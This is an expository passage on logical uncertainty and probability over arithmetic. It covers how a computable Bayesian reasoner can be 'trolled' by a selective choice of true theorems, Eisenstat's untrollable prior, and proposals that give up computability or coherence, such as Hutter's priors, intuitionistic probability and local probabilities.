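The results so far concern the credences a reasoner ends up with, but a reasoner also needs a rule for changing its credences when it sees a proof. Under the standard rule, *Bayesian updating*, the reasoner's new credence in s after learning t is its old P(s given t). If a computable reasoner applies this rule to theorems, someone who chooses which theorems it sees can move its credence in an open question up and down at will.

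### What a proved implication does to a credence

Learning that s implies r rules out the case in which s is true and r is false. The other cases keep their relative weights, so the credence in s may fall but cannot rise. Demski gives a real example in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, a forum post published no later than May 2016. The axiom of choice, part of set theory, is about selecting one element from each of many sets. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used it to prove that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this absurd may lose confidence in the axiom, as in the following table of invented numbers.

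| Case | Before learning of the proof | After |
|---|---|---|
| the axiom is true and the ball can be doubled | 30% | 60% |
| the axiom is true and the ball cannot be doubled | 50% | 0% |
| the axiom is false | 20% | 40% |

The odds in favour of the axiom fall from 4:1 to 3:2. In general, once the reasoner learns that s implies r, the odds of s become P(s and r)/P(not s). They fall by at least half if P(r given s) was at most 1/2.

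Conversely, a reasoner becomes more confident in a statement on learning that something plausible implies it. In 1984 Andreas Blass proved that the axiom of choice follows from the statement that every vector space has a basis. A reasoner who found the statement about bases plausible would become more confident in the axiom after learning of the proof.

### Conditioning on a whole theory

Garrabrant (2015), in *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*, used this effect to prove an impossibility theorem that does not mention computation. The theorem is about a function P(s|T), the probability of a sentence s for a reasoner who accepts the theory T. The function must have a value for every consistent T, including theories with infinitely many axioms. Garrabrant calls it coherent if it meets three conditions:

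1. If T proves that exactly one of several sentences is true, their probabilities given T add up to 1.
2. P(s and r | T) = P(r | T) × P(s | T with r added).
3. If s proves every sentence in T, then P(s | R with T added) is at least P(s | R), for any theory R.

The second condition is the rule for updating on a single sentence. The third means that a hypothesis never becomes less probable when the reasoner accepts some of its consequences. The theorem is that no coherent P of this kind satisfies strict non-dogmatism for every theory T at once, which would require giving probability 1 only to what T proves.

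Garrabrant's proof starts from the empty theory. The same steps work from PA, with Con(PA) as the sentence s:

1. Let T₀ be PA. At each stage, find a sentence r that Tₙ together with s neither proves nor refutes. Gödel's theorem supplies one, because Tₙ contains only n more sentences than PA.
2. Either "s and r" or "s and not r" has at most half the probability of s. If it is "s and r", add "s implies r" to the theory. Otherwise add "s implies not r". In both cases the odds of s fall by half or more.
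3. Repeat this forever, and let T∞ contain everything in all the Tₙ.
4. An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so "not s" proves every sentence added to PA. By the third condition, "not s" is at least as probable given T∞ as given any Tₙ. The odds of s given T∞ are therefore below every positive number, and P(not s | T∞) = 1.
5. But T∞ does not prove "not s". Each added sentence was consistent with s and the earlier ones, and a proof can use only finitely many of them.

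If the odds on s start even, they are at most 1 to 1,024 after ten steps and less than 1 to a billion after thirty. The credence in s stays positive after any finite number of steps and reaches 0 only at the jump to T∞. Only a starting probability of 1 for s would prevent this, but that would also be dogmatic, because PA does not prove s.

The commenter orthonormal was not dismayed by this result. T∞ contains an infinite amount of what the reasoner regards as evidence against s, so we should expect extreme odds before or after the reasoner accepts T∞.

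### Must a reasoner be able to accept any theory?

János Kramár replied to Garrabrant that a good conditional probability need not handle arbitrary theories, many of which no program can list. T∞ may well be a theory that no program can list, because the choice in step 2 depends on P's values.

Restricting T to theories that a program can list removes the conflict. Appel (2018) explains in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* that the variant of Demski's prior that draws random programs can give positive probability to an infinite list of sentences, such as the axioms of PA. Every consistent theory that a program can list has positive probability under this variant, since the first program drawn might be the one that lists it.

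Ordinary conditioning on such theories satisfies all three of Garrabrant's conditions. It is also strictly non-dogmatic. If T does not prove s, then adding "not s" to T gives another consistent theory that a program can list. That theory has positive probability, so P(s | T) is below 1.

Benya Fallenstein pointed out a drawback of the restriction. Suppose we add to the language a predicate Q that the axioms do not constrain, and let s be Q(0) and the successive sentences r be Q(1), Q(2) and so on. Then a program can list T∞ unless P's probabilities for sentences about Q are uncomputable. Fallenstein found this worrying because we want a reasoner to have opinions about computations that need more resources than it uses to form those opinions. Under the restriction, there are results of such computations that the reasoner cannot accept all together. But Fallenstein also thought that this made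 the difficulty sound like one of self-reference, which is a separate problem.

Garrabrant had asked whether the theorem still holds without the third condition. Charlie Steiner argued that the third condition follows from the other two. If s proves T, then s has the same probability as "s and T", so

P(s | R) = P(T | R) × P(s | R with T added).

The first factor on the right is at most 1, so the second is at least P(s | R), as the third condition requires. Garrabrant answered that this works only if T is finite, because infinitely many sentences can't be joined into one conjunction. The second condition adds one sentence at a time and never reaches T∞, so the proof needs the third condition for that step. He suspected that the theorem itself depends on the third condition.

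### How a choice of theorems can steer a reasoner

The sentences that make up T∞ need not be true, since the proof selects them only for their effect on P. Demski's result is more troubling because it uses nothing but theorems of PA. He imagines a troll who chooses which theorems to show a mathematician and never lies. The simplest version, which *All Mathematicians are Trollable* credits mainly to Garrabrant, makes four assumptions:

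- A program computes P to any required accuracy.
- P is *propositionally coherent*. It obeys the probability laws wherever the logical relations between sentences depend only on "and", "or", "not" and "implies".
- No theorem of PA has probability 0.
- When the reasoner learns a theorem t, it conditions on t.

The second assumption is much weaker than coherence, since a reasoner that meets it may be unsure of most theorems, so a program can compute such a P, although it cannot compute a coherent one. The third assumption is weaker than weak non-dogmatism, which applies to all true sentences, not just the provable ones.

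Under these assumptions, if the credence in x is strictly between 0 and 1, the troll can push it as close to 0 or 1 as desired. The proof relies on the theorems of PA and the sentences that PA refutes being *recursively inseparable*. This means that no program that answers "yes" or "no" for every sentence can answer "yes" for all theorems and "no" for all refutable sentences, even if it may give either answer for the rest.

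1. Suppose that P(t given x) were above one half for every theorem t. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so P(c given x) would be below one half for every refutable sentence c. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by computing P, which is impossible.
2. So some theorem t has P(t given x) of at most one half. (If the program only estimates P, the half becomes a slightly larger fraction, which makes no difference below.)
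3. "x implies t" is also a theorem, because t is. The troll reveals it, and the odds of x fall by half or more.
4. The updated credences still satisfy the assumptions, so the troll can find another theorem and repeat the step.

The troll can raise the credence in x by doing the same to "not x", and can alternate between raising and lowering it. Demski proves that one can insert extra theorems into any sequence of updates so that the credences in some undecidable sentences come arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often.

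The troll can also mislead the reasoner about a sentence that PA proves, by withholding its proof. The reasoner may become nearly certain that the sentence is false, and it corrects the mistake only when it sees the proof. So the problem matters even to someone who doesn't care about credences in sentences that PA can never settle.

### Updating on provability instead of truth

In Demski's own version, the reasoner conditions on "PA proves t" instead of t. He had proposed this rule in *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, where he wanted a reasoner to treat a proof found by another computer like one of its own, provided it knows both use the same logic. He also wanted the reasoner to approve, in advance, of how it would later respond to proofs.

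For this to work, learning that PA proves t must make the reasoner accept t. Demski therefore replaces propositional coherence with coherence under GLS, a logic of provability that contains the principle "if PA proves t, then t". A program can decide what follows in GLS, so it can still compute a suitable P.

This reasoner is trollable too, under slightly different conditions. If its credence in "PA does not refute x" is strictly between 0 and 1, the troll can keep halving the odds of that sentence. In GLS, x implies that PA does not refute x, so the credence in x falls as well. To raise the credence in x, the troll needs the credence in "PA proves x" to be strictly between 0 and 1. Demski concluded that the trouble comes from combining a computable P with Bayesian updating, though he thought changing the details might still help.

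### Could a reasoner predict the troll?

In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* (May 2016), Demski showed that a powerful reasoner can't defend itself against even a very simple troll by learning the troll's pattern. The defense seems plausible because a theorem that the reasoner fully expects to see doesn't change its probabilities. The simple troll goes through a list of all the theorems of PA, t₁, t₂, t₃, …, and reveals "x implies t₁", "x implies t₂" and so on.

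The argument is easiest to follow when the reasoner conditions on the theorems themselves. After n steps, the odds of x are

P(x and t₁ and … and tₙ)/P(not x).

Suppose these odds stayed above some positive number forever. A program could then go through the sentences in turn, using P to choose at random whether to accept each one or its negation. It would have a positive chance of accepting x and every theorem of PA, and so of producing a completion of PA. But a program that makes random choices and never revises them has no chance of producing a completion of PA. The odds must therefore fall to 0.

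The same troll works against every such reasoner and needs no information about P. It can follow a fast and completely predictable procedure, and it works even if the reasoner has far more computing power. If the reasoner proves a theorem before the troll presents it, the troll can't use that theorem to mislead it, because the reasoner has nothing to update on. But a reasoner that updates on its own proofs could mislead itself by finding them in a bad order, which the troll represents. Demski was more worried about this than about malicious outsiders.

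### Is Bayesian updating on proofs required?

Demski had wanted Bayesian updates because he thought that a reasoner could not otherwise approve of its future opinions. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, published a month later, he found that he had confused two kinds of approval. A reasoner may trust its future credences, in the sense that

P(φ given that my future credence in φ is p) = p.

Bayesian updating requires that, after the reasoner sees some evidence, its credences equal its earlier credences conditional on that evidence. Deference to its later credences implies this if the reasoner knows exactly how it will respond to the evidence. But a reasoner that is uncertain about mathematics may be unable to predict the result of its own later calculations. It can defer to that result, whatever it turns out to be, and still update in a way that does not match its earlier conditional credences.

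This weakens the case for the assumption that causes the conflict. Logical inductors, for instance, have credences that converge, and they do not update by conditioning on theorems. Eisenstat found another way to avoid the conflict, which keeps Bayesian updating but changes what the reasoner conditions on.

### Eisenstat's prior

*All Mathematicians are Trollable* already contains a hint of the solution, from a discussion at MIRI. Suppose someone shows you balls from a ball pit, and most of them are blue. Your conclusion about the rest should depend on whether the person picks balls at random or looks for blue ones. The trollable reasoner updates on each theorem without considering how that theorem was selected.

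Eisenstat's prior, which Demski presented in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (January 2018), includes a model of how the theorems arrive. It runs Demski's random process, drawing sentences from the distribution μ, but rejects a sentence only if it is propositionally inconsistent with those already kept.

The reasoner now treats the sequence of kept sentences as the sentences it will see proved, in that order. When the nth proof arrives and its conclusion is t, the reasoner conditions on "the nth sentence in the sequence is t", not on t alone. It then expects the process to keep drawing from μ as before.

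The two methods treat x differently when the reasoner learns that x implies t. If the reasoner conditions on the implication, it discards every sequence that contains both x and "not t", and x loses all the weight of those sequences. In Eisenstat's version, the implication is already in the sequence when the remaining draws begin. If x comes up next, the process keeps it, later rejects "not t", and draws again until it gets something consistent. So x keeps the weight of the sequences in which it comes up early.

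The table gives the credence in x for an artificial case with 22 equally likely sentences: x, ten theorems t₁ to t₁₀, and the negations of all eleven. The troll reveals that x implies t₁, then that x implies t₂, and so on.

| Implications revealed | Credence in x if the reasoner conditions on their truth | Credence in x under Eisenstat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 2 | 20% | 29% |
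| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |

The troll still has some influence, but only within limits. As long as nothing revealed so far settles x propositionally, the next draw is x with probability at least μ(x) and "not x" with probability at least μ(not x). The credence in x therefore stays between μ(x) and 1 − μ(not x), whatever the troll reveals. In the example, μ(x) is 1/22, so the credence cannot fall below about 4.5%.

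Eisenstat's prior satisfies the first three assumptions of the trolling theorem. A program can compute it to any accuracy, because checking propositional consistency takes finite time and the program can calculate how many draws make it almost certain that the process has settled a given sentence. Only the fourth assumption fails, because the reasoner does not condition on t alone. If it did, the prior would be trollable.

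### Why the credences converge

Even if the credence in ψ is bounded, it could oscillate within the bounds forever. Proving that it converges takes a separate argument, which a reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician* made more precise in a comment.

For any small number ε, we can choose a finite set of sentences that includes ψ and "not ψ" and leaves out less than μ(ψ) × ε/2 of the total weight of μ. For example, if μ(ψ) is 1% and ε is 10%, the set must leave out less than 0.05% of the weight. With probability above 1 − ε/2, repeated draws then reach ψ before any sentence outside the set, so draws from the set alone determine whether the process keeps ψ.

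A finite set of sentences has only finitely many combinations of truth values, so after some stage the proofs have ruled out every combination they ever will. Later proofs then change the credence in ψ by less than ε. Since this holds for every ε, the credence converges. The limit depends only on which sentences the reasoner eventually sees, not on their order.

Suppose Eisenstat's reasoner eventually sees every theorem of PA. If a finite set of sentences is inconsistent with PA, it becomes propositionally inconsistent with the theorems seen once the reasoner sees the theorem that refutes the sentences' conjunction. The reasoner's credences therefore converge to those of Demski's prior over PA. This limit is coherent and strictly non-dogmatic, and no troll can prevent the reasoner from approaching it through Bayesian updates. But like Demski's prior, the reasoner never becomes certain of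 a true generalisation that PA cannot prove.

### The price of being untrollable

Readers of Demski's cartoon version, *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, raised two objections. The first is that the bound is weak for most sentences. The weights of all sentences under μ add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a weight above 1%, and the bound does not keep the credence in any other sentence between 1% and 99%. If μ gives a sentence a weight of one in a billion, the troll may be able to push its credence almost that low. Convergence ensures that such swings eventually die down, but it does not limit their size before then.

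The second objection is that the prior avoids manipulation in a way that one commenter called "a bit cheaty". However many implications of the form "x implies t" the reasoner sees, it never concludes that more are coming. It always expects the next sentence to come from μ, restricted to the sentences that are still consistent. By contrast, someone who had seen many blue balls in a row would normally begin to expect another blue one.

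Appel tried to build a prior that learns more. His process also draws random programs that accept or reject lists of sentences, and treats each program as a possible rule that the theorems obey, such as propositional consistency or "trust the output of this machine". The process drops a program that exceeds its time limit, rejects the sentences seen so far, or rejects both a sentence and its negation. When the remaining programs differ on which of two sentences comes next, the process picks one at random, with probability proportional to the weight of the programs that favor it.

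Appel hoped that the true rules would survive and come to dominate, but he described much of the argument as handwaving and soon found a gap. A rule weaker than full propositional consistency can lead to a position where it forbids both φ and its negation. The prior then assigns a probability close to 1 that a rule which has held so far will fail. Appel also found it hard to combine such a prior with ordinary sequence prediction. The program can compute the prior to any accuracy only because φ or its negation is almost certain to appear by a known time, but a reasoner that has learned how a theorem prover works may expect to see neither for an extremely long time.

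In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Demski returned to the problem of evidence that someone else has selected. Suppose a reasoner believes that a speaker is honest, and one of its hypotheses is that the speaker will eventually state every theorem of PA. If enough of the speaker's statements fit this hypothesis, the reasoner's credence in it may rise above one half. Since the reasoner believes whatever the speaker will say, it must then give every theorem a credence above one half and every refutable sentence a credence below one half. But a program that computed such credences would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do. Eisenstat's reasoner avoids this problem because it expects the speaker to keep drawing sentences from μ no matter how many theorems it has heard.

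## Should computability, coherence or the range of sentences be given up?

A coherent reasoner that a program can approximate cannot become certain of every true Π1 sentence. Achieving that certainty requires giving up computability, relaxing coherence, or not assigning probabilities to some sentences.

### Counting fewer sentences as possible

Hutter and colleagues drop computability. They want a prior for a reasoner that learns general laws from instances, and they require it to satisfy both the full Gaifman condition and Cournot's principle that possible sentences have positive probability. These requirements conflict if "possible" means true in some model, so they count a sentence as possible only if it is true in some *separating* model.

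Roughly, a model is separating if, whenever two properties that the language can express differ in the model, they differ on some object that the language can name. In one example from Hutter and colleagues, the language has a single name, a, and a single predicate, p. The sentence "a has p, but something lacks p" is true in a model with two objects, but it is not true in any separating model, because the object that lacks p has no name. Under the Gaifman condition, the probability of "everything has p" depends only on named objects, so it equals the probability of "a has p". The probability of "a has p, but something lacks p" must then be 0, while the strong form of Cournot's principle would require it to be positive.

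With this definition of "possible", the construction is short:

1. List all the sentences that have a separating model: χ₁, χ₂, χ₃ and so on.
2. For each χᵢ, choose one separating model in which it is true.
3. Give that model the weight 1/(i(i+1)). The weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, and they add up to exactly 1.
4. Let P(φ) be the total weight of the chosen models in which φ is true.

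Every possible sentence has positive probability because its own model contributes to that probability. The full Gaifman condition holds because, in a separating model, "for every x, ψ(x)" is true exactly when ψ is true of every named object.

In arithmetic, the named objects are 0, 1, 2 and so on. The negation of Con(PA) is true only in models where an unnamed, nonstandard number seems to encode a proof of 0 = 1, so the negation counts as impossible even though PA cannot refute it. In general, an arithmetic sentence is possible together with Peano's axioms exactly when it is true. The two principles agree because the definition of "possible" already includes arithmetical truth.

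The definition also depends on the vocabulary. Hutter and colleagues prove that any set of sentences with a model has a separating model once the language has enough additional names. In the example with a and p, one more name is enough. Their logic also omits an operator that forms descriptions such as "the one thing that lacks B". If a nonstandard number is the only exception to B, this operator gives it a name, and the Gaifman condition must then take nonstandard numbers into account. Hutter and colleagues don't know how to prevent this, but they can express the same claims without the operator.

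### What the distribution can learn

The reward is a theorem about learning. Hutter and colleagues prove that a distribution can confirm every universal hypothesis that has a separating model if and only if it satisfies both the full Gaifman condition and their version of Cournot's principle. To confirm a hypothesis here means that its probability approaches 1 as the reasoner conditions on more and more of its instances. Since the hypothesis implies its instances,

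P(for every x, ψ(x), given the first n instances) = P(for every x, ψ(x)) / P(the first n instances).

The ratio approaches 1 exactly when the denominator approaches the numerator, which the Gaifman condition guarantees, and the numerator is positive, which Cournot's principle guarantees.

Suppose a reasoner gives probability 1% to the hypothesis that a coin always lands heads, and otherwise takes the coin to be fair. Its credence in the hypothesis rises to 24% after five heads in a row, 91% after ten and 99.99% after twenty. A reasoner that starts out certain the coin is fair also satisfies the Gaifman condition, but it gives the hypothesis probability 0, and no run of heads can change that.

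### Is an ideal that no program approximates any use?

Hutter and colleagues also describe a general procedure that builds such distributions by assigning probabilities to one sentence after another. They acknowledge that the procedure "is not an algorithm, since satisfiability is not decidable". Oracles for the halting problem do not help much, because each adds only one level of the arithmetical hierarchy, while this distribution, once conditioned on Peano's axioms, is right about sentences at every level.

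Hutter and colleagues argue that such a distribution is still worth studying, partly because results about infinite limits are usually easier to obtain than results about finite stages. They expect the infinite case to show what a good finite prior looks like. According to Demski, Hutter has also argued that the distribution represents how well one could learn from experience if one's mathematical beliefs were infallibly correct, and is not meant to represent uncertainty about undecidable statements.

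This is a reasonable defence if the subject is coins or ravens. It doesn't help someone who wants a credence in Goldbach's conjecture, because the distribution gives the conjecture probability 1 or 0 once Peano's axioms are accepted. It is also unclear what approximating the ideal would mean. If a program is designed to match the distribution on all Π1 sentences, its credences will break the laws of probability elsewhere, by the proof with the sentence D. A program that keeps the laws must depart from the distribution on some Π1 sentences, and the ideal does not show which departure is better.

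### Distributions that are certain of arithmetic from the start

Gaifman and Snir's distributions give every arithmetical truth probability 1 before the reasoner has observed anything, so the reasoner doesn't need Peano's axioms as evidence.

The remaining uncertainty is empirical, and Gaifman and Snir prove strong results about it. If a true hypothesis starts with a positive probability, then under general conditions its probability tends to 1, with probability 1, as evidence accumulates. They call two distributions compatible if both give probability 0 to the same sentences, and they require somewhat more for distributions that are not definable in arithmetic. Under general conditions, compatible distributions approach each other as evidence accumulates, again with probability 1. Neither result applies to pure arithmetic, where the reasoner has nothing to learn.

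Their finding that less dogmatic probabilities must be more complex also matters for Hutter and colleagues. To see why the finding holds, suppose that arithmetic can define the probability a distribution gives to every finite run of coin tosses. Consider the sequence in which each toss has the less likely outcome under that distribution, given the earlier tosses (heads if there is a tie). Because arithmetic defines the distribution, a sentence in the language can describe the whole sequence. The first n tosses have probability at most 2^(−n), so this sentence has probability 0, even though it is true in a possible world.

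A more complex distribution can give this sentence a positive probability, but if that distribution is also definable in arithmetic, the same argument produces another sentence with probability 0. Hutter and colleagues require all such sentences to have positive probability. Their distribution, conditioned on Peano's axioms, is therefore not definable in arithmetic, and so not computable, even for empirical questions as simple as the outcomes of finite runs of coin tosses.

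### Bets that may never pay

Demski preferred to keep computability and suggested weakening coherence. He observed that the Dutch book argument assumes every bet is eventually settled, whereas a bet on an undecidable sentence may never be. Suppose a ticket on φ pays $1 once someone proves φ, a ticket on "not φ" pays $1 once someone proves "not φ", and the reasoner buys and sells both at prices set by its credences. The table shows a bookmaker's profit for two incoherent pairs of credences.

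| | Credences add up to 120%, and the bookmaker sells both tickets | Credences add up to 70%, and the bookmaker buys both tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Someone proves φ or "not φ" | $0.20 | $0.30 |
| Nobody ever proves either | $1.20 | −$0.70 |

The bookmaker is sure to profit only in the first case, so the argument still rules out P(φ) and P(not φ) adding up to more than 1, but no longer rules out a sum below 1. A reasoner might give 30% to φ and 20% to its negation and leave the other half unassigned.

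*Intuitionistic probability* allows such gaps. It replaces classical logic with intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "φ or not φ" as a general law. Brian Weatherson gave axioms for it in 2003. They keep the rule that a sentence is at most as probable as anything it implies, and the rule that

P(φ) + P(ψ) = P(φ or ψ) + P(φ and ψ).

However, the impossibility result still holds with gaps of this kind. The proof with D uses only the consequence rule and the exclusion rule, and both follow from Weatherson's axioms. If φ has probability 1 and implies ψ, then ψ has probability 1. If φ and ψ cannot both be true, then "φ and ψ" has probability 0, so P(φ) + P(ψ) is at most 1. In that case, if φ has probability 1, ψ has probability 0. The derivations in the proof are finite calculations and comparisons of numbers, which are also valid in intuitionistic logic. So no program can approximate an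 intuitionistic probability function that assigns 1 to every true Π1 sentence.

The argument from unsettled bets also gives little support to that certainty. If a ticket on Con(PA) pays only when PA proves Con(PA), it never pays, and a reasoner who knows this should price it at $0. Gaifman inductivity, however, requires a credence of 1, which would justify a price of $1 only if the ticket paid when Con(PA) is true, whether or not PA proves it. But then either the ticket on Con(PA) or the ticket on its negation is always worth $1, even if nobody can tell which.

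### Sampling only Π1 sentences

At the 2013 workshop where Sawin proved his theorem, Marcello Herreshoff proposed a more radical change, which was to have Demski's random process draw only Π1 sentences. Demski's prior fails to become certain of a true Π1 sentence because the process may draw "some x lacks R" first, and the restriction prevents that draw.

The table extends the earlier invented example for Demski's prior. Herreshoff's version never draws "some x lacks R", so only the generalisation φ and the false claims about particular numbers remain.

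| Claims about particular numbers that checks have exposed | Credence in φ under Demski's prior | Credence in φ if the process draws only Π1 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 67% |
| half | 57% | 80% |
| 90% | 65% | 95% |
| all | 67% | 100% |

The credence now rises to 1, as inductivity requires. The reasoner can still be uncertain while checking, and a program can approximate the process for Π1 sentences.

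But with probability 1, the ideal process produces the same theory, PA plus all the true Π1 sentences. PA refutes every false Π1 sentence, so the process discards it. Every true one is consistent with PA and the other true ones, so the process keeps it when it comes up. P(φ), the probability that the resulting theory proves φ, is therefore always 0 or 1. For some sentences, P(φ) and P(not φ) are both 0, and these are the gaps.

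The gaps have some attractive features. Everything the theory proves is true, so the reasoner never becomes certain of a falsehood. It also becomes certain of every true Σ2 sentence, and Demski noted that it might therefore keep some of the self-knowledge he wanted. If the twin prime conjecture is false, the theory refutes it, because its negation is a Σ2 sentence. So if the conjecture falls in a gap, it is true, but the reasoner could not tell that it was in a gap. At higher levels of the arithmetical hierarchy, a sentence in a gap may be true or false.

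The impossibility result still applies to this proposal. The theory is consistent and closed under deduction, so P satisfies both the consequence rule and the exclusion rule, and P assigns probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence. No program can approximate such a P. Godziszewski's version of Jeroslow's theorem covers exactly this theory.

The consequences of Π1 sentences cause the problem. Suppose that there are infinitely many twin primes. At any stage of the search, the false claim "no twin primes lie beyond m" is still unrefuted if m is large enough, and it implies that there are only finitely many. A program that accepts the consequences of every unrefuted claim would eventually refute each of these claims, but another would always remain, so it would forever accept that there are only finitely many twin primes. It could lower its credence in consequences that it derives late, as the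 reasoner that ranks derivations does, but that would break the consequence rule. It could also give no credences to sentences above the Π1 level. This is consistent, but it leaves out the twin prime conjecture and most of what the reasoner might want to know about itself. Demski thought the approach rather extreme and perhaps too limiting, though he liked the general idea of weakening coherence.

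### How much incoherence would be needed?

Another way to weaken coherence is to allow violations but measure their size. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, propose this as a guide to personal uncertainty about logic and mathematics. They start from a challenge by the statistician Leonard Savage, who asked how to represent uncertainty so that one can learn just by thinking or computing.

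A rate of incoherence compares the loss a bookmaker can guarantee with the amount at stake. For example, suppose that a reasoner gives 60% to φ and 60% to its negation, and that one of the two bets is sure to pay. A bookmaker sells it a $1 ticket on each for $1.20 in total and has to pay back $1. The reasoner loses $0.20 of the $1.20 it staked, a rate of one sixth. This is a sensible way to judge a reasoner that has not finished thinking, because some incoherence is then unavoidable and the aim is to reduce it.

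For a reasoner that is certain of every true Π1 sentence, however, the rate can't shrink to 0. Take the sentence D with thresholds of 0.49 and 0.51:

- If D is true, the reasoner becomes certain of a Π1 sentence that implies D, but its credence in D is at most 51%. A bookmaker can sell it a ticket on the Π1 sentence for $1 and buy one on D for at most $0.51. The second ticket pays whenever the first does, so the bookmaker keeps at least $0.49.
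- If D is false, the reasoner becomes certain of a Π1 sentence that excludes D, but its credence in D is at least 49%. A bookmaker can sell it both tickets for at least $1.49 and will have to pay on at most one of them.

In both cases the reasoner loses at least about a third of what it stakes, even at its limiting credences. Any computable, convergent reasoner that keeps full inductivity is at least this incoherent. The bets concern a sentence about the reasoner itself, so its credences about primes might still be nearly coherent.

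### Credences only for questions that PA can settle

One could also keep the laws of probability and apply them to fewer sentences. A forum author has proposed doing this with the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s to predict sequences of 0s and 1s. The prior averages over all programs that might generate a sequence, giving shorter programs more weight. A program can approximate it but not compute it exactly.

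The proposal treats arithmetic as a sequence of bits. Bit N is 1 if PA proves the Nth sentence and 0 if PA refutes it. The reasoner searches through all derivations and conditions on each bit as it finds the proof or refutation, which updates its credences in the remaining sentences. Its credence in every sentence that PA settles eventually reaches the correct value, 1 or 0. The author deliberately asks for nothing more and thinks that the probabilities of undecidable sentences such as Con(PA) don't matter.

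The criteria for the limit no longer conflict on this restricted range. The only correct limits are 1 for theorems and 0 for refutable sentences, and even a program that only searches for proofs reaches them. A good proposal therefore has to do better than proof search at finite stages. The author expected the universal prior to pick up patterns among the theorems long before the search found their proofs.

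A commenter pointed out that nobody had proved this. The known results are about predicting a bit after seeing all the earlier ones, whereas proofs arrive out of order and patterns may connect any bits. The author withdrew the claim and gave a simple example of what can go wrong, in which a prior gives half its weight to "all even-numbered bits are 0 and the others are random" and half to "all odd-numbered bits are 0 and the others are random". If every bit turns out to be 0, the credence that all even-numbered bits are 0 falls to 1/3 after the first bit, returns to 1/2 after the second, and alternates between these values forever.

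This happens because the universal prior gives probability 0 to the sequence that occurs. It gives positive probability to every computable sequence, but no computable sequence agrees with PA on all the sentences PA decides, since PA's theorems and refutable sentences are recursively inseparable. So the author's original hope remains unproved.

Another commenter objected that a short program can search all derivations up to length 10¹⁰⁰, print the results, and guess at random where it found nothing. This program would predict every bit that the reasoner ever sees, so it and its variants would come to dominate the average, and it is far too slow to be useful. The author suggested replacing the universal prior with one that also favours fast programs.

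Even if these problems have solutions, the reasoner can't tell which sentences are in its range. For example, nobody knows whether PA settles Goldbach's conjecture. The natural response is to read the credence as conditional on PA settling the question. If someone gives 90% to "PA proves it", 1% to "PA refutes it" and 9% to "it is true but PA cannot prove it", the conditional credence is 90/91, or about 98.9%, while the credence that the conjecture is true is 99%. The difference is small here but would be large for Con(PA), where almost all the credence should go to "it is true but PA cannot prove it".

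Undecidable Π1 sentences also matter more than the author suggests. Con(PA) implies that no search, however long, will find a PA derivation of 0 = 1, and finding one would refute it. Someone who relies on PA has a reason to care about that. The author's indifference is easier to accept for sentences higher in the arithmetical hierarchy, which no finite computation can refute.

### Gaifman's local probabilities

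In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), Gaifman restricted the range in another way, one that depends on the reasoner rather than on PA. In outline, he considers a limited stock of sentences and the deductions the reasoner can make with them. Sentences that the reasoner can show to be equivalent count as the same event, and the laws of probability apply to these events. The probabilities are coherent only locally, relative to those sentences and deductions.

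A reasoner who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π still knows that exactly one of the ten sentences "The digit is 0" to "The digit is 9" is true. Giving each sentence a probability of 10% is locally coherent, but coherence over all sentences would require probability 1 for the true one and 0 for the others. Calculating the digit changes the reasoner's resources, and therefore which probabilities count as locally coherent.

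Local probabilities also allow a reasoner to learn by checking instances of φ, although such checks cannot change the limiting credences of a coherent reasoner. A reasoner with limited resources may be unsure of an instance it has not yet computed. If its credence in φ is 50% and its credence in the next instance is 80%, then a successful check raises its credence in φ to 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. This is much closer to how mathematicians treat numerical evidence than the behavior of limiting credences is.

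Seidenfeld and colleagues list relaxing the usual closure conditions on the set of events among the existing replies to Savage, and Gaifman's account takes this approach. Its main weakness is that local coherence requires very little. If the reasoner considers only "the digit is 7" and its negation, 50% for each is as coherent as 10% and 90%, and the laws of probability give no reason to prefer the better answer. As Eells observed, a bookmaker with more computing power can still guarantee a win.

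The account also leaves open how the probabilities should change when the reasoner acquires new resources. Gaifman accepts that subjective probabilities shift with the context of reasoning, but someone who wants to improve an opinion by thinking needs a rule for moving from one context to the next. If a program supplies such a rule, the available sentences and deductions eventually include all those of PA, and the credences converge, then their limit is coherent over all sentences. The limit therefore gives some true Π1 sentences probabilities arbitrarily close to 0, as does every other coherent distribution that a program approximates.
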